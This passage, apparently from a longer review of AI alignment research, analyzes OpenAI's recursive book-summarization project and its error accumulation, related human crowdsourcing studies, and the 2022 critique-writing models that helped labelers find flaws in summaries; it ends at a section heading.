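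Suppose a leaf summary says that the butler inherits the house, when in the novel it goes to the dead man's brother. By this rule, a height-1 summary that repeats the mistake is accurate, while one that correctly names the brother, perhaps because the novel was in the model's pretraining data, is inaccurate. The labeler has no reason to suspect the mistake unless another summary also mentions the inheritance. For the final summary of an average book, the labeler would read about three summaries totaling at most 1,152 tokens, around 1% of the book's length, all written by models at lower levels.

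Labelers also rated how coherent the inputs to composition tasks were, and they could send feedback on inputs that people had written. The ratings were only for evaluation and diagnosis and did not change how labelers carried out the main task.

Wu and colleagues left a better arrangement for later work. The labeler would judge each summary as a summary of the original text, using the model's summaries from lower in the tree only as help. If these were confusing or contradictory, the labeler could go back to the book, and a model that answered questions about the book would make this easier. The reward at the top of the tree would then reflect how good a summary of the book the model had written. Wu and colleagues found this appealing, but their models could not process enough text, and it would have complicated both their software and the labelers' work.

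The last duty, staying honest and helpful, also depended on the labelers. Nothing in the system tested honesty separately. Only the examples the labelers wrote and their preference for accurate summaries favored true statements over plausible ones in training. Above the leaves, a summary counted as accurate if it was faithful to what another model had written.

### A partial form of amplification

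Wu and colleagues describe their method as a specific version of iterated amplification, except that the division of the task is fixed and training starts from the leaves instead of using the whole tree. This description fits the written summaries well. When a labeler summarizes a set of lower-level summaries, the result is H(Q; Aₙ), a person's answer with help from copies of the current model, and the next model learns to reproduce it. Training on comparisons departs from the 2018 experiments, which used only supervised learning, but it is consistent with the original proposal, in which Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would learn a reward function from the person and their helpers and then train a model to maximize it.

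The fixed division is a significant concession because the person in the 2018 scheme sets the standard for a good answer partly by choosing what to ask, while the labelers could decide only how to combine the summaries they got.

Unlike the models that Christiano and colleagues trained, the book summarizer learned only single steps, so it needs the whole tree every time it summarizes a book. Wu and colleagues considered training a model to go straight from book to summary, but it would have needed a far larger input and saved little computation, since most of the computation goes into the leaves. The tree also helps people check the system's work. If a statement in the final summary looks wrong, a person can trace it through the lower summaries to the passage it came from.

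### Help with evaluation

Wu and colleagues also describe their method as recursive reward modeling. Jan Leike, who managed the project with Christiano, had proposed it at DeepMind. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which people first train a model A₁ by rewarding its behavior. Each model Aₖ₋₁ then helps people evaluate the behavior of the next model, Aₖ, which learns a harder task. The proposal assumes that judging a result is often easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues regarded it as a kind of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling instead of imitation, so the two descriptions of the book summarizer don't conflict.

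One of their examples is a model that writes a fantasy novel. A person would have to read the entire book to judge it, so other models summarize the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop. The book summarizer has a similar structure if the lower-level summaries are seen as help for the labeler. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presented the project this way, with the model's chapter summaries saving people time when they evaluate the summary of the whole book. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) listed the project among the company's efforts to train models that assist human evaluation.

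In the fantasy novel example from Leike and colleagues' 2018 proposal, the person still judges the novel itself and can open the book if they doubt the plot summary they were given as an aid. Labelers in the book project judged higher-level summaries against the lower-level summaries they had been given as help, so the lower-level summaries also determined what counted as correct. Letting labelers consult the original book, which Wu and colleagues put off, would have been much closer to the 2018 proposal. The helpers in that proposal also had a different job from the model they helped to evaluate, whereas in the book project the same model wrote the summaries on both levels. Any habit of leaving things out of the lower summaries could therefore affect the upper ones too.

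OpenAI called the project the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques. It was large, with around 100,000 labels and summary trees that covered entire novels. But it was a limited test of whether people can supervise a model with a model's help, because the labelers could not tell when the help was wrong. A year later, OpenAI warned that AI assistance can amplify even subtle biases and inconsistencies in the assistant. Leike and colleagues had left open whether one model's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next, or whether training could reduce them, for instance with models that look for errors. The book summarizer had no such models, and a mistake in a leaf summary could reach the top of the tree without any person or model comparing it with the text.

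## What the book summarizer achieved and where its errors came from

Labelers who judge one node at a time cannot tell whether the summary at the top of the tree is a good summary of the book, so Wu and colleagues had people read whole books. They took Goodreads' 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent for the models to have seen in training, and assigned two labelers to each. Both labelers read the book and summarized it, then rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7.

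### Ratings from people who had read the books

Labelers gave a 6 to slightly more than 5% of the summaries from the best 175-billion-parameter model and a 5 to slightly more than 15%. OpenAI considered a 6 similar to the average human-written summary. Each model wrote three summaries of every book, with the text divided in different places each time, so 5% is about six summaries out of 120. On average, the models' summaries were still far worse than people's. The ratings were fairly consistent, since labelers agreed nearly 80% of the time about the relative quality of the models' summaries.

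Even a highly rated summary could contain a serious mistake. Ann Napolitano's novel *Dear Edward* is about a boy who is the only survivor of a plane crash. One of the model's summaries received a 6 both overall and for accuracy. In it, Edward gets a letter from a man named Mark, who has left him $7.3 million in his will. According to a labeler's summary, Mark was a passenger on the plane, and his brother Jax gives Edward the money.

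The models did better on nonfiction, although Wu and colleagues had trained them mostly on novels. Six of the 40 books were nonfiction, and they ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th by the average rating of the models' summaries. The researchers acknowledged that six books are not strong evidence, but the result makes sense, because a work of history usually states its main points, while readers of a novel often have to infer them from scenes far apart.

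### Comparisons and written examples

At 175 billion parameters, the models trained with RLHF did significantly better on full books than the model trained only by behavioral cloning. The advantage was smaller at 6 billion parameters. One of the behavioral cloning model's summaries of *Dear Edward* received a score of 1 and consists almost entirely of the same sentence about Edward being famous because he survived, repeated over and over.

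This comparison favored the RLHF models, which had learned from many more labels. For a fairer one, Wu and colleagues trained 6-billion-parameter models to summarize passages from the start of a book, using different mixtures of written summaries and comparisons produced by the same trained labelers. The hours below are estimated from how long the labelers took on leaf tasks.

| Training data | Estimated labeler time | Result |
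|---|---|---|
| 10,000 written summaries | 1,080 hours | Baseline |
| 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons | 690 hours | About as good as the baseline |
| 20,000 written summaries | 2,170 hours | Slightly better than the baseline |
| 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons | 1,380 hours | Significantly better than 20,000 written summaries |

At both sizes, the mixture took about 36% less labeler time. Stiennon and colleagues had left open whether comparisons were a better use of that time. Here they were, at least for leaf tasks and once the model could already write a reasonable summary. Additional written summaries brought diminishing returns. This fits Christiano's 2016 suspicion that a model trained to earn high ratings could make fuller use of its abilities than one trained to predict what a person would write.

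### Results on two existing benchmarks

Wu and colleagues also tested the summarizer on BookSum, a dataset of books with human-written summaries. The 175-billion-parameter models beat earlier systems by 3 to 4 points on ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with the human-written one. They came close to a method that uses the human summary to pick the best-matching sentences from the book. But the models' final summaries were much shorter than the human ones, so the researchers joined the summaries from one level below the top and submitted those, which means the scores don't cover the last and hardest step. The models may also have seen some of these books during pretraining, although the researchers thought, after reading the summary trees, that the summaries mostly reflected the text.

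NarrativeQA is a set of questions about books and film scripts. Wu and colleagues gave the model-written summaries to a separate question-answering model with 3 billion parameters, which scored up to 21.6 on one version of ROUGE. The best earlier system scored 32.0 with far fewer parameters, and OpenAI had to amend its original claim about this benchmark after learning of that work. Answers based on summaries from one level below the top scored higher than answers based on the final summaries, 21.0 compared with 18.5 for the same model, because the last step had dropped some of the information needed to answer the questions.

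A bigger problem with this test is that the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did well on it without any summary. Given only the questions and a few examples of the task, it beat every published result on all measures except one, where it came very close. It had probably memorized enough about the books, or the Wikipedia articles the questions came from, to answer without reading them. A correct answer on NarrativeQA is therefore weak evidence that a tree has passed information up from the text. The books from 2020 are a better test for this reason.

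In a small experiment on the same questions, Wu and colleagues added the question to the input at every node of the tree and told the model to answer it or, failing that, to summarize whatever was relevant. They judged that the top-level output correctly answered 29 of 100 questions and partly answered or allowed a correct inference for another 8. With ordinary summaries, the figures were 10 and 12. The exact numbers mean little, because they marked the answers themselves and many of the questions turned out to belong to a different book from the one supplied. Still, only the model's instructions had changed, and it could find considerably more in the text when it was given the question at every node.

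Hugh has this advantage in HCH because he asks each copy for what he needs. The book summarizer could have it too, but only by rerunning the whole tree for each question.

### How errors build up

Labelers rated the full-book summaries significantly lower than the summaries from any of the separate tasks in the tree. Wu and colleagues attributed this to errors that accumulate at each level and all count against the final summary. The standard of judgment also changed, since labelers who had read the book no longer had to accept the lower-level summaries as true.

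A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly small errors can matter. In a tree of height 3, a fact from the book has to get through four summaries to reach the reader. Suppose the fact belongs in the final summary, and each of the four steps keeps it intact with probability p, independently of the others:

chance that the fact reaches the top = p⁴

If p is 90%, a fact has about a 66% chance of surviving. A plot twist that depends on two such facts from different parts of the book survives about 43% of the time. If p is 99%, these figures rise to 96% and 92%. A labeler at one node might consider 90% good work, but keeping most of these plot twists through the whole tree requires a rate closer to 99%.

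Real errors are not independent. A mistaken summary also serves as background for later passages, so one mistake about a character's identity can affect several summaries. But an important fact usually comes up more than once in a novel, so there are several chances to keep it. The calculation only shows why errors that seem tolerable at each node can add up to a poor summary.

Shorter trees have fewer steps at which to lose information, but their leaves have to cover longer passages. In hindsight, Wu and colleagues thought their leaf passages were too long. The reward model did not work as well on them as it had on Reddit posts, and the team might have seen progress much sooner with shorter passages. But each leaf summary would then have been based on even less of the story, and longer books could have needed another level of summaries.

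### Little gain from training higher in the tree

A model trained only on the first subtree, with its 10 to 13 passages and one composition task, did about as well on full books as a model trained on the full tree. This is encouraging because the model had learned to combine summaries at heights it had never practiced on. But the labels from the rest of the tree brought no clear improvement, even though they were closest to the real goal and were supposed to teach the model to summarize a whole book well.

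The last 175-billion-parameter model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Before the final test, Wu and colleagues had already seen this in the ratings for individual tasks and decided to use the earlier model for their other results. They still included the later model in the test.

The researchers could not explain the decline. They had done little tuning of the largest models because of the cost. Only about a third of the tasks they chose for reinforcement learning were leaves, compared with roughly nine in ten when the model summarizes a real book. Their best full-tree model had become worse at the lower levels in exchange for doing better higher up, but a similar trade-off is an unlikely explanation for the decline because the last model got lower ratings at every height. Neither its starting model nor its reward model had become significantly worse at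 the lower-level tasks, so the researchers suspected the reinforcement learning itself, though they could not rule out a bug or chance.

Wu and colleagues observed that labelers agreed with one another less when they rated the input summaries as less coherent. Amplification depends on people judging better with a model's help than without it, but here poor help made their judgments less reliable, and the model then learned from those judgments. The problem is likely to be worst near the top of the tree, where the inputs have been summarized the most times. Wu and colleagues thought that moving up the tree too early might be one reason why full-tree training helped so little.

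### Confused characters and missing context

Labelers reported that the model's most frequent and severe problem was mixing up characters. It attributed actions to the wrong person, got relationships wrong, and sometimes gave the protagonist the name of a minor character or of the book's author. Long dialogues and unclear pronouns made this worse.

*In an Instant*, a novel by Suzanne Redfearn, is hard to summarize because its narrator, Finn, dies in a crash near the beginning and watches over her family as a ghost. One model summary, which received a 2, never mentions Finn. In that summary, the crash kills her best friend, Mo, but two paragraphs later Mo is at a wedding, arranging a dance partner for her mother. A reader can spot this contradiction without knowing the novel, but the node that wrote the final summary did not fix it.

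In other cases the model lacked information it needed. Wu and colleagues give an example from *Pride and Prejudice*, in which someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the leaf task did not include enough of it, and the model wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage".

This mistake is easy to make, and it is hard to correct later because the nodes above cannot check it against the chapter. They are also likely to keep it, since a marriage proposal is a major event in a novel, whereas they could safely have dropped a request for a dance.

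### Importance that emerges later

A node's summary can also be accurate but omit a detail that becomes important later, such as a muddy boot that identifies a murderer. Wu and colleagues thought a fixed tree would have trouble with such details.

The summarizer doesn't always fail, because novelists often repeat an important clue when they explain it. In Jennifer Weiner's *Big Summer*, the murderer is a woman who once took a college entrance exam for the victim. The model's summary, which received a 5, names the suspect and mentions the exam. The model did not need to spot the clue early, since the characters uncover the old scandal when they investigate the murder.

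Themes that no character ever explains are harder to capture. Wu and colleagues describe a book in which many small details gradually suggest love or resentment. Each detail is too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the pattern is lost before the composition nodes combine the summaries. They doubted that even a model that learned how to divide the book would solve this completely. Such a model would have to notice the pattern before it could know which details to ask for.

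Labelers had related complaints that many of the finished summaries listed disconnected events and missed what the story was about. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he had been president. The model also favored earlier parts of a book and had trouble with flashbacks. More training on the top-level task might have made the summaries less like lists, but training at that level had proved difficult.

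### Knowledge from outside the book

The model's summaries sometimes included details that were not in any node's input. One test book was *The Ballad of Songbirds and Snakes*, a prequel to the *Hunger Games* trilogy. The model had encountered this fictional world before, though not this book, and a labeler noticed that the summary mentioned characters from the trilogy who do not appear in the prequel.

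Wu and colleagues confirmed the effect by renaming many of the characters in a Harry Potter book before the model summarized it. They renamed the villain Voldemort, whom other characters call "you-know-who", but the model still translated "you-know-who" as Voldemort.

This kind of knowledge can be useful. The model correctly translated a Spanish phrase in an English novel, and it knew that Anakin Skywalker's daughter in *Star Wars* is Leia when the passage did not mention it. Hugh would also use what he already knows. But someone who relies on a summary needs to know whether a statement comes from the book, and the summarizer did not distinguish what it remembered from what it had read there. For a well-known novel, the model could fill in from memory something that the lower summaries had lost, which would hide the tree's failure.

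### Whether people would make the same mistakes

A person shown only the passage the model saw would probably also miss a clue that looked trivial there. In *Context Trees*, Verroios and Bernstein (2014) tested something similar with people recruited online. They divided a 104-minute film and a short story of about 4,200 words into roughly 30 scenes each and asked workers how important each scene was. Some workers saw only four consecutive scenes, while others saw the whole film or read the whole story. Four experienced reviewers provided the standard for comparison.

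People who saw only four scenes did badly. Verroios and Bernstein then tried a method that began like the book summarizer. Workers summarized scenes, and other workers combined the summaries until there was one for the whole story. A second set of workers then went back down this tree of summaries from the top, rating each part with the summaries above it in view. For choosing up to eight of the film's most important scenes, this method was right three to four times as often as the people who saw only four scenes. For choosing up to 11 scenes from the story, it was right about 50% more often on average. In both cases it came close to the results of people who had seen everything.

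The short story, Barbara D'Amato's *Hard Feelings*, depends on clues that a summarizer could easily miss. Two police officers disagree about whether a man in a burning apartment felt warm or cold, and one of them is accused of leaving him to die. One officer had just been handling snow and the other had been touching a hot wall, so the same skin felt different to each. The scenes with the snow and the wall look like routine action until the ending explains them. Both the reviewers and the tree put these scenes among the five most important.

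These results support part of the defense. People are also poor at judging importance from a fragment, so that failure is weak evidence that the model was a worse node than a person. But the problem comes from how this tree passes information, and a different tree could reduce it. In the book summarizer, the model summarizes each passage at the leaves without knowing how the story ends. A second pass with that knowledge might have let it add the muddy boot to its summary.

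The film tree cost $210, while paying people to watch the entire film cost $80, so such a pass makes sense mainly when the material is too long for anyone to get through. Rating a scene is also easier than writing a summary, and an average book in Wu and colleagues' training data was more than 20 times as long as the story. Showing workers just the top-level summary helped almost as much as the full second pass for the story, but not for the film, because the film's summary left out too much of the plot. A novel would probably have the same problem.

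The defense does not excuse every mistake. Under the labelers' guidelines, someone who could not tell whether "her hand" meant a dance or a marriage should have written "[maybe]", but the model stated one reading as fact. A careful person would also notice that Mo had died before the wedding, and would not add characters from another book just because the setting was familiar.

Labelers also sometimes had more context than the model. For the passages at the start of a book, one labeler usually did all the tasks in a row and remembered the previous pages, while the model had only short summaries of them. Wu and colleagues listed this among their mistakes, though they did not expect it to affect their conclusions. It could have taught the model to make claims that its input did not support, for example if labelers wrote that a character wants a dance because they remembered a ballroom the model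 never saw. The researchers did not test whether this happened.

### Errors of the division and errors of the model

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, offer a useful way to separate the causes. They consider a system that cuts up a long text, has models process the parts and then combines the results. Its score, as a fraction of the best possible score, is a product:

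fraction kept = division × combination × local work

The division term is the fraction of the possible score that remains if every part gets the best possible answer and an ideal combiner puts the answers together. The combination term is the fraction of that score kept when the real combiner uses the same answers. The local-work term is the fraction of the remaining score kept when real answers, with their mistakes, replace the ideal ones. The three terms multiply, so if they were 0.8, 0.9 and 0.85, the system would keep about 61% of the possible score. A perfect model could raise this only to 80%, because the division would still lose the other 20%.

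The formula describes a single round of combining, but the same distinction helps explain the book summarizer's errors. The answers in the table are judgments based on the examples above, because Wu and colleagues did not measure these causes separately.

| Error | Could a careful person avoid it with the same input? | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a clue that matters only later | Rarely | Division |
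| Missing a theme spread over many small details | Rarely | Division |
| Repeating a plausible mistake from a lower summary | Not without the book | Model error that the division hides |
| Taking a dance for a marriage proposal | Yes, by marking the uncertainty | Both |
| Contradicting itself about who died | Yes | Model |
| Adding characters from another book | Yes | Model |

Confusion between characters is the hardest error to trace because the model may have misread a clear sentence, or two leaf summaries may have used different names for the same character, making the next summary up ambiguous to write. Wu and colleagues thought that joining summaries probably made the confusion worse. Verroios and Bernstein had a similar problem with human workers, who might use a character's first name in one summary and last name in another, so they gave the workers a standard list of names, which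 the book summarizer did not have.

Wu and colleagues would have needed trees with people at every node to measure how much the division itself lowers summary quality. That would have taken too much labor for training, but it looks feasible for a few test books, since filling in one tree would take people about as long as the two labelers already spent reading and summarizing each test book. If the resulting summaries had been nearly as good as those by people who had read the book, most of the shortfall would be due to the model. If they had been no better than the model's, the division would be the main problem. Without this comparison, it is unclear from the low average rating whether a better model in the same tree would have been enough.

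Wu and colleagues put off letting labelers consult the book, though they thought it might have helped with the accumulation of errors. Consulting the book would address mistakes that the tree currently hides.

Later evidence from a system without human labelers is modestly encouraging. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) gave language models relevant source passages along with the summaries to be combined. When they checked the claims in summaries of one novel by hand, the share that was fully correct rose from 59.1% to 72.7%. When passages replaced the summaries being combined, the share was only 48.8%, so those summaries still helped. Across 194 books, the improvement was smaller. An automatic score based on agreement with an expert's summary rose from 42.2 to 45.6, while two scores for consistency with the book itself hardly changed.

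Access to the source helps labelers catch false statements more than omissions. A labeler who doubts a summary's claim that the butler inherits the house can find the passage and check. If none of the summaries mentions the muddy boot, the labeler has no reason to look for it and would have to read much of the book to notice the omission.

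## Critique-writing models as aids to human evaluators (2022)

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to write critiques, each describing one flaw in an answer, and tested whether people who saw them found more flaws. A critique might point out that a summary omits a detail, which a person checking the summary is unlikely to notice. In the book project, labelers at the higher nodes had only model-written summaries to work from. In this study, both the labelers and the critique model had the original text, so a labeler who doubted a critique could check it against the text.

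Unlike the book summarizer, the critique models had only supervised training, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Saunders and colleagues list this as a limitation, because reinforcement learning had significantly improved similar models such as InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF to follow instructions. They also thought their model was unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written. Supervised training therefore limits how much the model can add to people's own abilities, but it also never rewarded the model for criticism that merely sounded convincing. OpenAI researchers later trained critics with RLHF for *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024).

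### Why a critic suits recursive reward modeling

In recursive reward modeling, the helper model's task must be simpler and narrower than the one it helps people judge, since otherwise the people training the helper would face the original problem again. For example, Leike and colleagues imagined one model that runs experiments and writes a research paper, and another that reviews the paper. Reviewing a paper takes much less work than writing one, and people could train the reviewer by judging its reviews. As the tasks get harder, people do a smaller share of the checking and leave more of the details to models they have come to trust.

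Critiques fit this scheme because checking a stated flaw is usually easier than finding it. A programmer might need hours to find a bug in a long program but only a minute to confirm it once someone has named the line. In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike similarly argued that an assistant that helps evaluate an answer has an easier task than the model that wrote it, which makes the assistant easier to evaluate.

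Saunders and colleagues compare several training methods by what people have to provide. Three of them are relevant here:

| Method | What people provide | What the model learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | Examples of answers | Answers like the ones people wrote |
| RLHF | Judgments of answers | Answers in which people find no flaws |
| Recursive reward modeling, two steps | Judgments of critiques, then judgments of answers made with a critic's help | Answers in which people find no flaws even with a critic's help |

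In symbols, the last row asks for an answer x that satisfies

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

This means that there is an answer x such that, for every critique y, a person who has considered y still accepts x. The critic searches for flaws, so the person only has to decide whether the critique is right. A further model that critiques the critiques would add another "there is" or "for every" to the formula, which allows for harder questions. The analogy, which comes from complexity theory, describes an ideal case in which the critic finds a flaw whenever there is one and the person always judges the critique correctly.

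Some tasks are far from this ideal. Saunders and colleagues mention climate change, where judging a proposed solution may raise complex economic questions, and answering those may require predicting the effects of climate change. No part of the problem is then clearly simpler than the whole. Leike, a co-author of the critique paper, gives other exceptions in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether someone else has forged it. And if people cannot safely run a program, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a flaw its author has hidden.

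The evaluation also has to cover everything that matters, because training may push the next model in any direction on an aspect nobody checks. Leike and colleagues suggested that one model could propose how to divide up the evaluation and another could point out what the proposal missed. Saunders and colleagues instead gave the model the same open request for a flaw eight times and relied on randomness in its output to produce different critiques.

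### One model for answering, criticizing and improving

The main task was topic-based summarization, which means summarizing only what a text says about a particular topic. Labelers wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries based on over 2,000 passages from short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. They chose questions that a reader could not answer with a keyword search, and usually included one about a topic that the passage did not cover, for which the correct answer was blank.

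One example question is about the setting of a story in which a quiet king gives no orders and does all the work himself. At the end, the narrator thanks him and calls him "Minecraft Steve", which reveals that the story is set in the video game *Minecraft*. Saunders and colleagues trained each model on all of the following tasks together. The last column gives the number of training examples for topic-based summarization. The passage is part of the question.

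| Task | What the model receives | What it produces | In the *Minecraft* example | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Question | An answer | The setting is a medieval kingdom | 6,235 |
| Critiqueability | Question and answer | Whether the answer has any flaws | Yes | 31,279 |
| Critique | Question and answer | A description of one flaw | The answer should mention the video game | 15,277 |
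| Helpfulness | Question, answer and critique | Whether the critique is valid and helpful | Yes | 41,724 |
| Refinement | Question and answer, with or without a critique | A better answer | The setting is a medieval kingdom in *Minecraft* | 14,323 |

The original answer also has a sentence about what the narrator has always wondered, which has little to do with the setting. The critique does not mention it because each critique is limited to one flaw, so it remains in the improved version. To judge an answer well, a person needs several critiques and also has to notice flaws that none of them mention.

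For the yes-or-no tasks, the researchers used the probabilities that the model assigned to the two words:

score = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

A helpfulness score of 0.8 means that the model estimates an 80% chance that a labeler would find the critique valid and helpful. The score matters because the model always writes a critique when asked for one, even if the answer is perfect.

Training one model on every task also meant that the critic was as capable as the model whose answers it criticized. Saunders and colleagues expected that if the answering model "knew about" a mistake, the critic would too. The setup resembles HCH, where the person who checks an answer and the person who wrote it are copies of each other. However, the critic and the answering model are also likely to miss the same mistakes.

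### Three rounds of data collection

Saunders and colleagues collected the data in rounds because the later tasks needed output from earlier models. Labelers first wrote questions about a passage and answered them, and the researchers trained a model on these answers alone.

Labelers then rated several of this model's answers to each question from 1 to 7 and ranked them. They listed the flaws in each answer, roughly from most to least serious, and marked each flaw as minor, medium, major or critical. Each level was meant to be about twice as severe as the one below it. When the researchers wanted refinements, labelers also rewrote the answer after each critique, building on their previous version. An answer counted as flawless only if the labeler had no critiques, and any rating below 7 required at least one critique.

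After another round of training, the model could write critiques itself. Labelers judged 8 to 16 of them for each answer, and could add their own if they saw a flaw the model had missed. The researchers used these judgments only as further supervised examples, from which the model learned to predict which critiques people would find helpful.

The final training set also included question-answering and general summarization tasks from earlier in the project. The model learned to predict only the human-written part of each example, not earlier models' answers or critiques.

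### The assistance experiment

To find out whether critiques help people, Saunders and colleagues gave labelers a question and a summary and asked them for as many different critiques of the summary as they could write. Labelers were to read only as much of the passage as they needed. They had no time limit but were supposed to take long enough to cover all possible critiques at least 90% of the time. The passages were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long, mostly longer than those in training, because the researchers hoped longer texts would make the effect of assistance easier to see.

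For each question there were three kinds of summary:

- one written by the same model that wrote the critiques
- one that a labeler had written honestly
- one in which the same labeler had deliberately hidden a flaw.

Each question had six conditions, because labelers critiqued three kinds of summary both with and without the model's help. A different labeler worked in each condition, and none of them had seen the passage before.

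Labelers with help saw eight critiques from the best model, minus any duplicates. The model scored each critique for helpfulness, and labelers saw the highest-scoring ones first, with the scores next to them. They could click a button to adopt a critique and then edit it, or write their own. They also rated the summary from 1 to 7 and marked the severity and category of each flaw.

Labelers who were given model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws overall, and more in each kind of summary. They spent about an extra minute on each additional flaw but were otherwise no slower. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and most were omissions, but labelers also found more major and critical flaws and somewhat more inaccuracies.

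| Measure | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which labelers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Deliberate flaws found | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Critiques of misleading summaries that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Valid and novel critiques per misleading summary | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |

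The first two rows show that help made labelers more critical of the model's summaries, but not whether their criticisms were correct. The hidden flaws provide a better test, because the writer of each misleading summary recorded what was wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues had asked the writers for severe flaws that readers would take a long time to find, such as a contradiction of something the passage only implies. The writers later checked whether other labelers had found the flaw, and judged whether those labelers' other critiques were valid.

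One question was about the duties of two government bodies in Azerbaijan. The misleading summary included the claim that the Ministry of Internal Affairs prevents criminal offenses by judges, which the passage did not support. A labeler without help complained only that the summary left out some duties, while a labeler with help adopted a model-written critique of the false claim.

In the table, ± is one standard error. The increase in hidden flaws found, from 27% to 45%, is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The relative increase is about two-thirds, although the paper's introduction gives it as 50%. The change in critiques that were both valid and novel is small enough to be due to chance. Even with help, labelers missed more than half of the flaws that someone had deliberately hidden in a text of at most a few thousand words.

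### Good help or deference

Labelers edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. Perhaps most of the critiques were good enough to use unchanged, but labelers may also have adopted them without checking very carefully.

The validity judgments are the best evidence that labelers were checking the model's critiques. If they had accepted bad ones, the share of valid critiques should have fallen, but it barely changed. The number of invalid critiques still rose, because labelers with help wrote more critiques. The figures in the table imply an increase from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 invalid critiques per misleading summary. Training a summarizer on these critiques would therefore mean using more correct critiques and more mistaken ones, in about the same proportion as before.

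This check also covers only summaries with a known flaw. The model critiques perfect summaries too, and deference would do the most damage there, because a labeler who believes every criticism will often be right about a bad summary but always wrong about a perfect one. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one. They did not test this directly, which they could have done by adding plausible but false critiques to the list and counting how many labelers adopted them.

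In an early version of the experiment, labelers who saw eight critiques recorded only 1.31 flaws per summary, so they must have left most of the critiques unused. Some of this may be skepticism, but many of the model's critiques also repeat one another. For a summary about the family of Noël Oakeshott, a British woman with four children, five of the model's eight critiques were about the children's missing names, and a labeler would need only one of these.

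A few randomly chosen cases from the experiment show how differently labelers used the help. One passage described soldiers taking away the father of a girl called Yafa. In the model's summary, Yafa was instead afraid that the soldiers would take her candy. One of the model's critiques was only that the answer was incorrect, which was too vague to be much use by itself. The labeler adopted it but supplied most of the substance, adding what had happened in the passage, including that Yafa could not give her father his gloves in time.

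Another summary described a man finding a co-worker, Mike, dead on the ground. A labeler without help objected that the narrator ran to Mike's cart rather than walked. The labeler with help missed this and adopted the model's comment that the summary "includes extraneous information not useful for the task", a stock phrase the model also used about other summaries. The model gave this comment a helpfulness score of only 0.16, so the labeler evidently didn't rely on the score. It is hard to see what the comment contributed.

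The ratings did not always follow from the critiques. A misleading summary of the passage about Yafa included the false claim that soldiers took her mother. A labeler adopted a correct critique of this claim, marked the mistake as critical, and then rated the summary 7 out of 7. This may have been a slip, but a training method that used only the ratings would have treated the summary as perfect.

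These examples are too few to show how often labelers deferred. Together with the validity figures, they suggest that labelers used some judgment, but not always enough to check the model reliably. In an amplification tree, a person's power to reject a bad reply is useful only if they look for its mistakes.

### Comparisons, quotes and fewer critiques

Saunders and colleagues first tried using critiques to help labelers compare answers. They treated the combined judgment of five people without help as correct and tested whether critiques brought a single labeler closer to it. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, but the improvement from the model's critiques was small and within the margin of error. Labelers compared answers faster with help, but measuring the effects took so much labeling that the researchers gave up on this version.

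This negative result is important because reward models usually learn from comparisons. Finding more flaws should help people choose the better of two answers, but the experiment could not show that it did. The standard of five unaided people was also imperfect. If all five missed a subtle error that the critique identified, the labeler who used the critique would count as wrong.

The researchers also trained the model to support its critiques with quotes. When a labeler clicked on a critique, the interface highlighted the relevant words in the passage or the summary and provided buttons for jumping to them. The quotes saved labelers a little under a minute but didn't help them find more flaws. Highlighting the longest stretches of text shared by the critique and the passage saved almost as much time, so the model's choice of quotes added little.

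An earlier test compared different numbers of critiques:

| Critiques shown | Minutes per summary | Flaws found per summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 ± 0.31 | 0.74 ± 0.05 |
| 4 | 5.82 ± 0.27 | 1.06 ± 0.07 |
| 8 | 6.26 ± 0.27 | 1.31 ± 0.08 |

Labelers shown four critiques found 0.32 more flaws per summary than those working without critiques, and labelers shown eight found a further 0.25. Neither group spent longer on each summary than the labelers without critiques. Four critiques may have saved time, but the difference of 0.45 minutes is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

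### How the critiques compared with other critiques

Saunders and colleagues also had labelers judge critiques from different sources, using only answers in which people had found a flaw. Labelers found the best critique model's critiques helpful substantially less often than those written by people. The model could still be useful in the main experiment without being better than a person, because labelers had several critiques to choose from and the model sometimes noticed what they had overlooked.

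As a baseline, the researchers used a model trained in the style of InstructGPT from the same pretrained model. They prompted it with either instructions for writing a critique or a few examples. Its critiques were helpful less often than those of the model trained on human-written critiques, but the researchers found them "surprisingly helpful" for a model with no training on the task.

So the ability to criticize a summary did not come entirely from the 15,277 human-written critiques. A model that people had trained to follow general instructions already had some of that ability, so later researchers might need much less specialized data. We can learn little from the comparison about whether RLHF itself makes better critics, because the baseline was trained on general instructions and the critique model was trained for this task. We also can't tell whether the baseline would have helped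 labelers find more flaws, because the assistance experiment used only the best critique model.

### An easy task with no answer key

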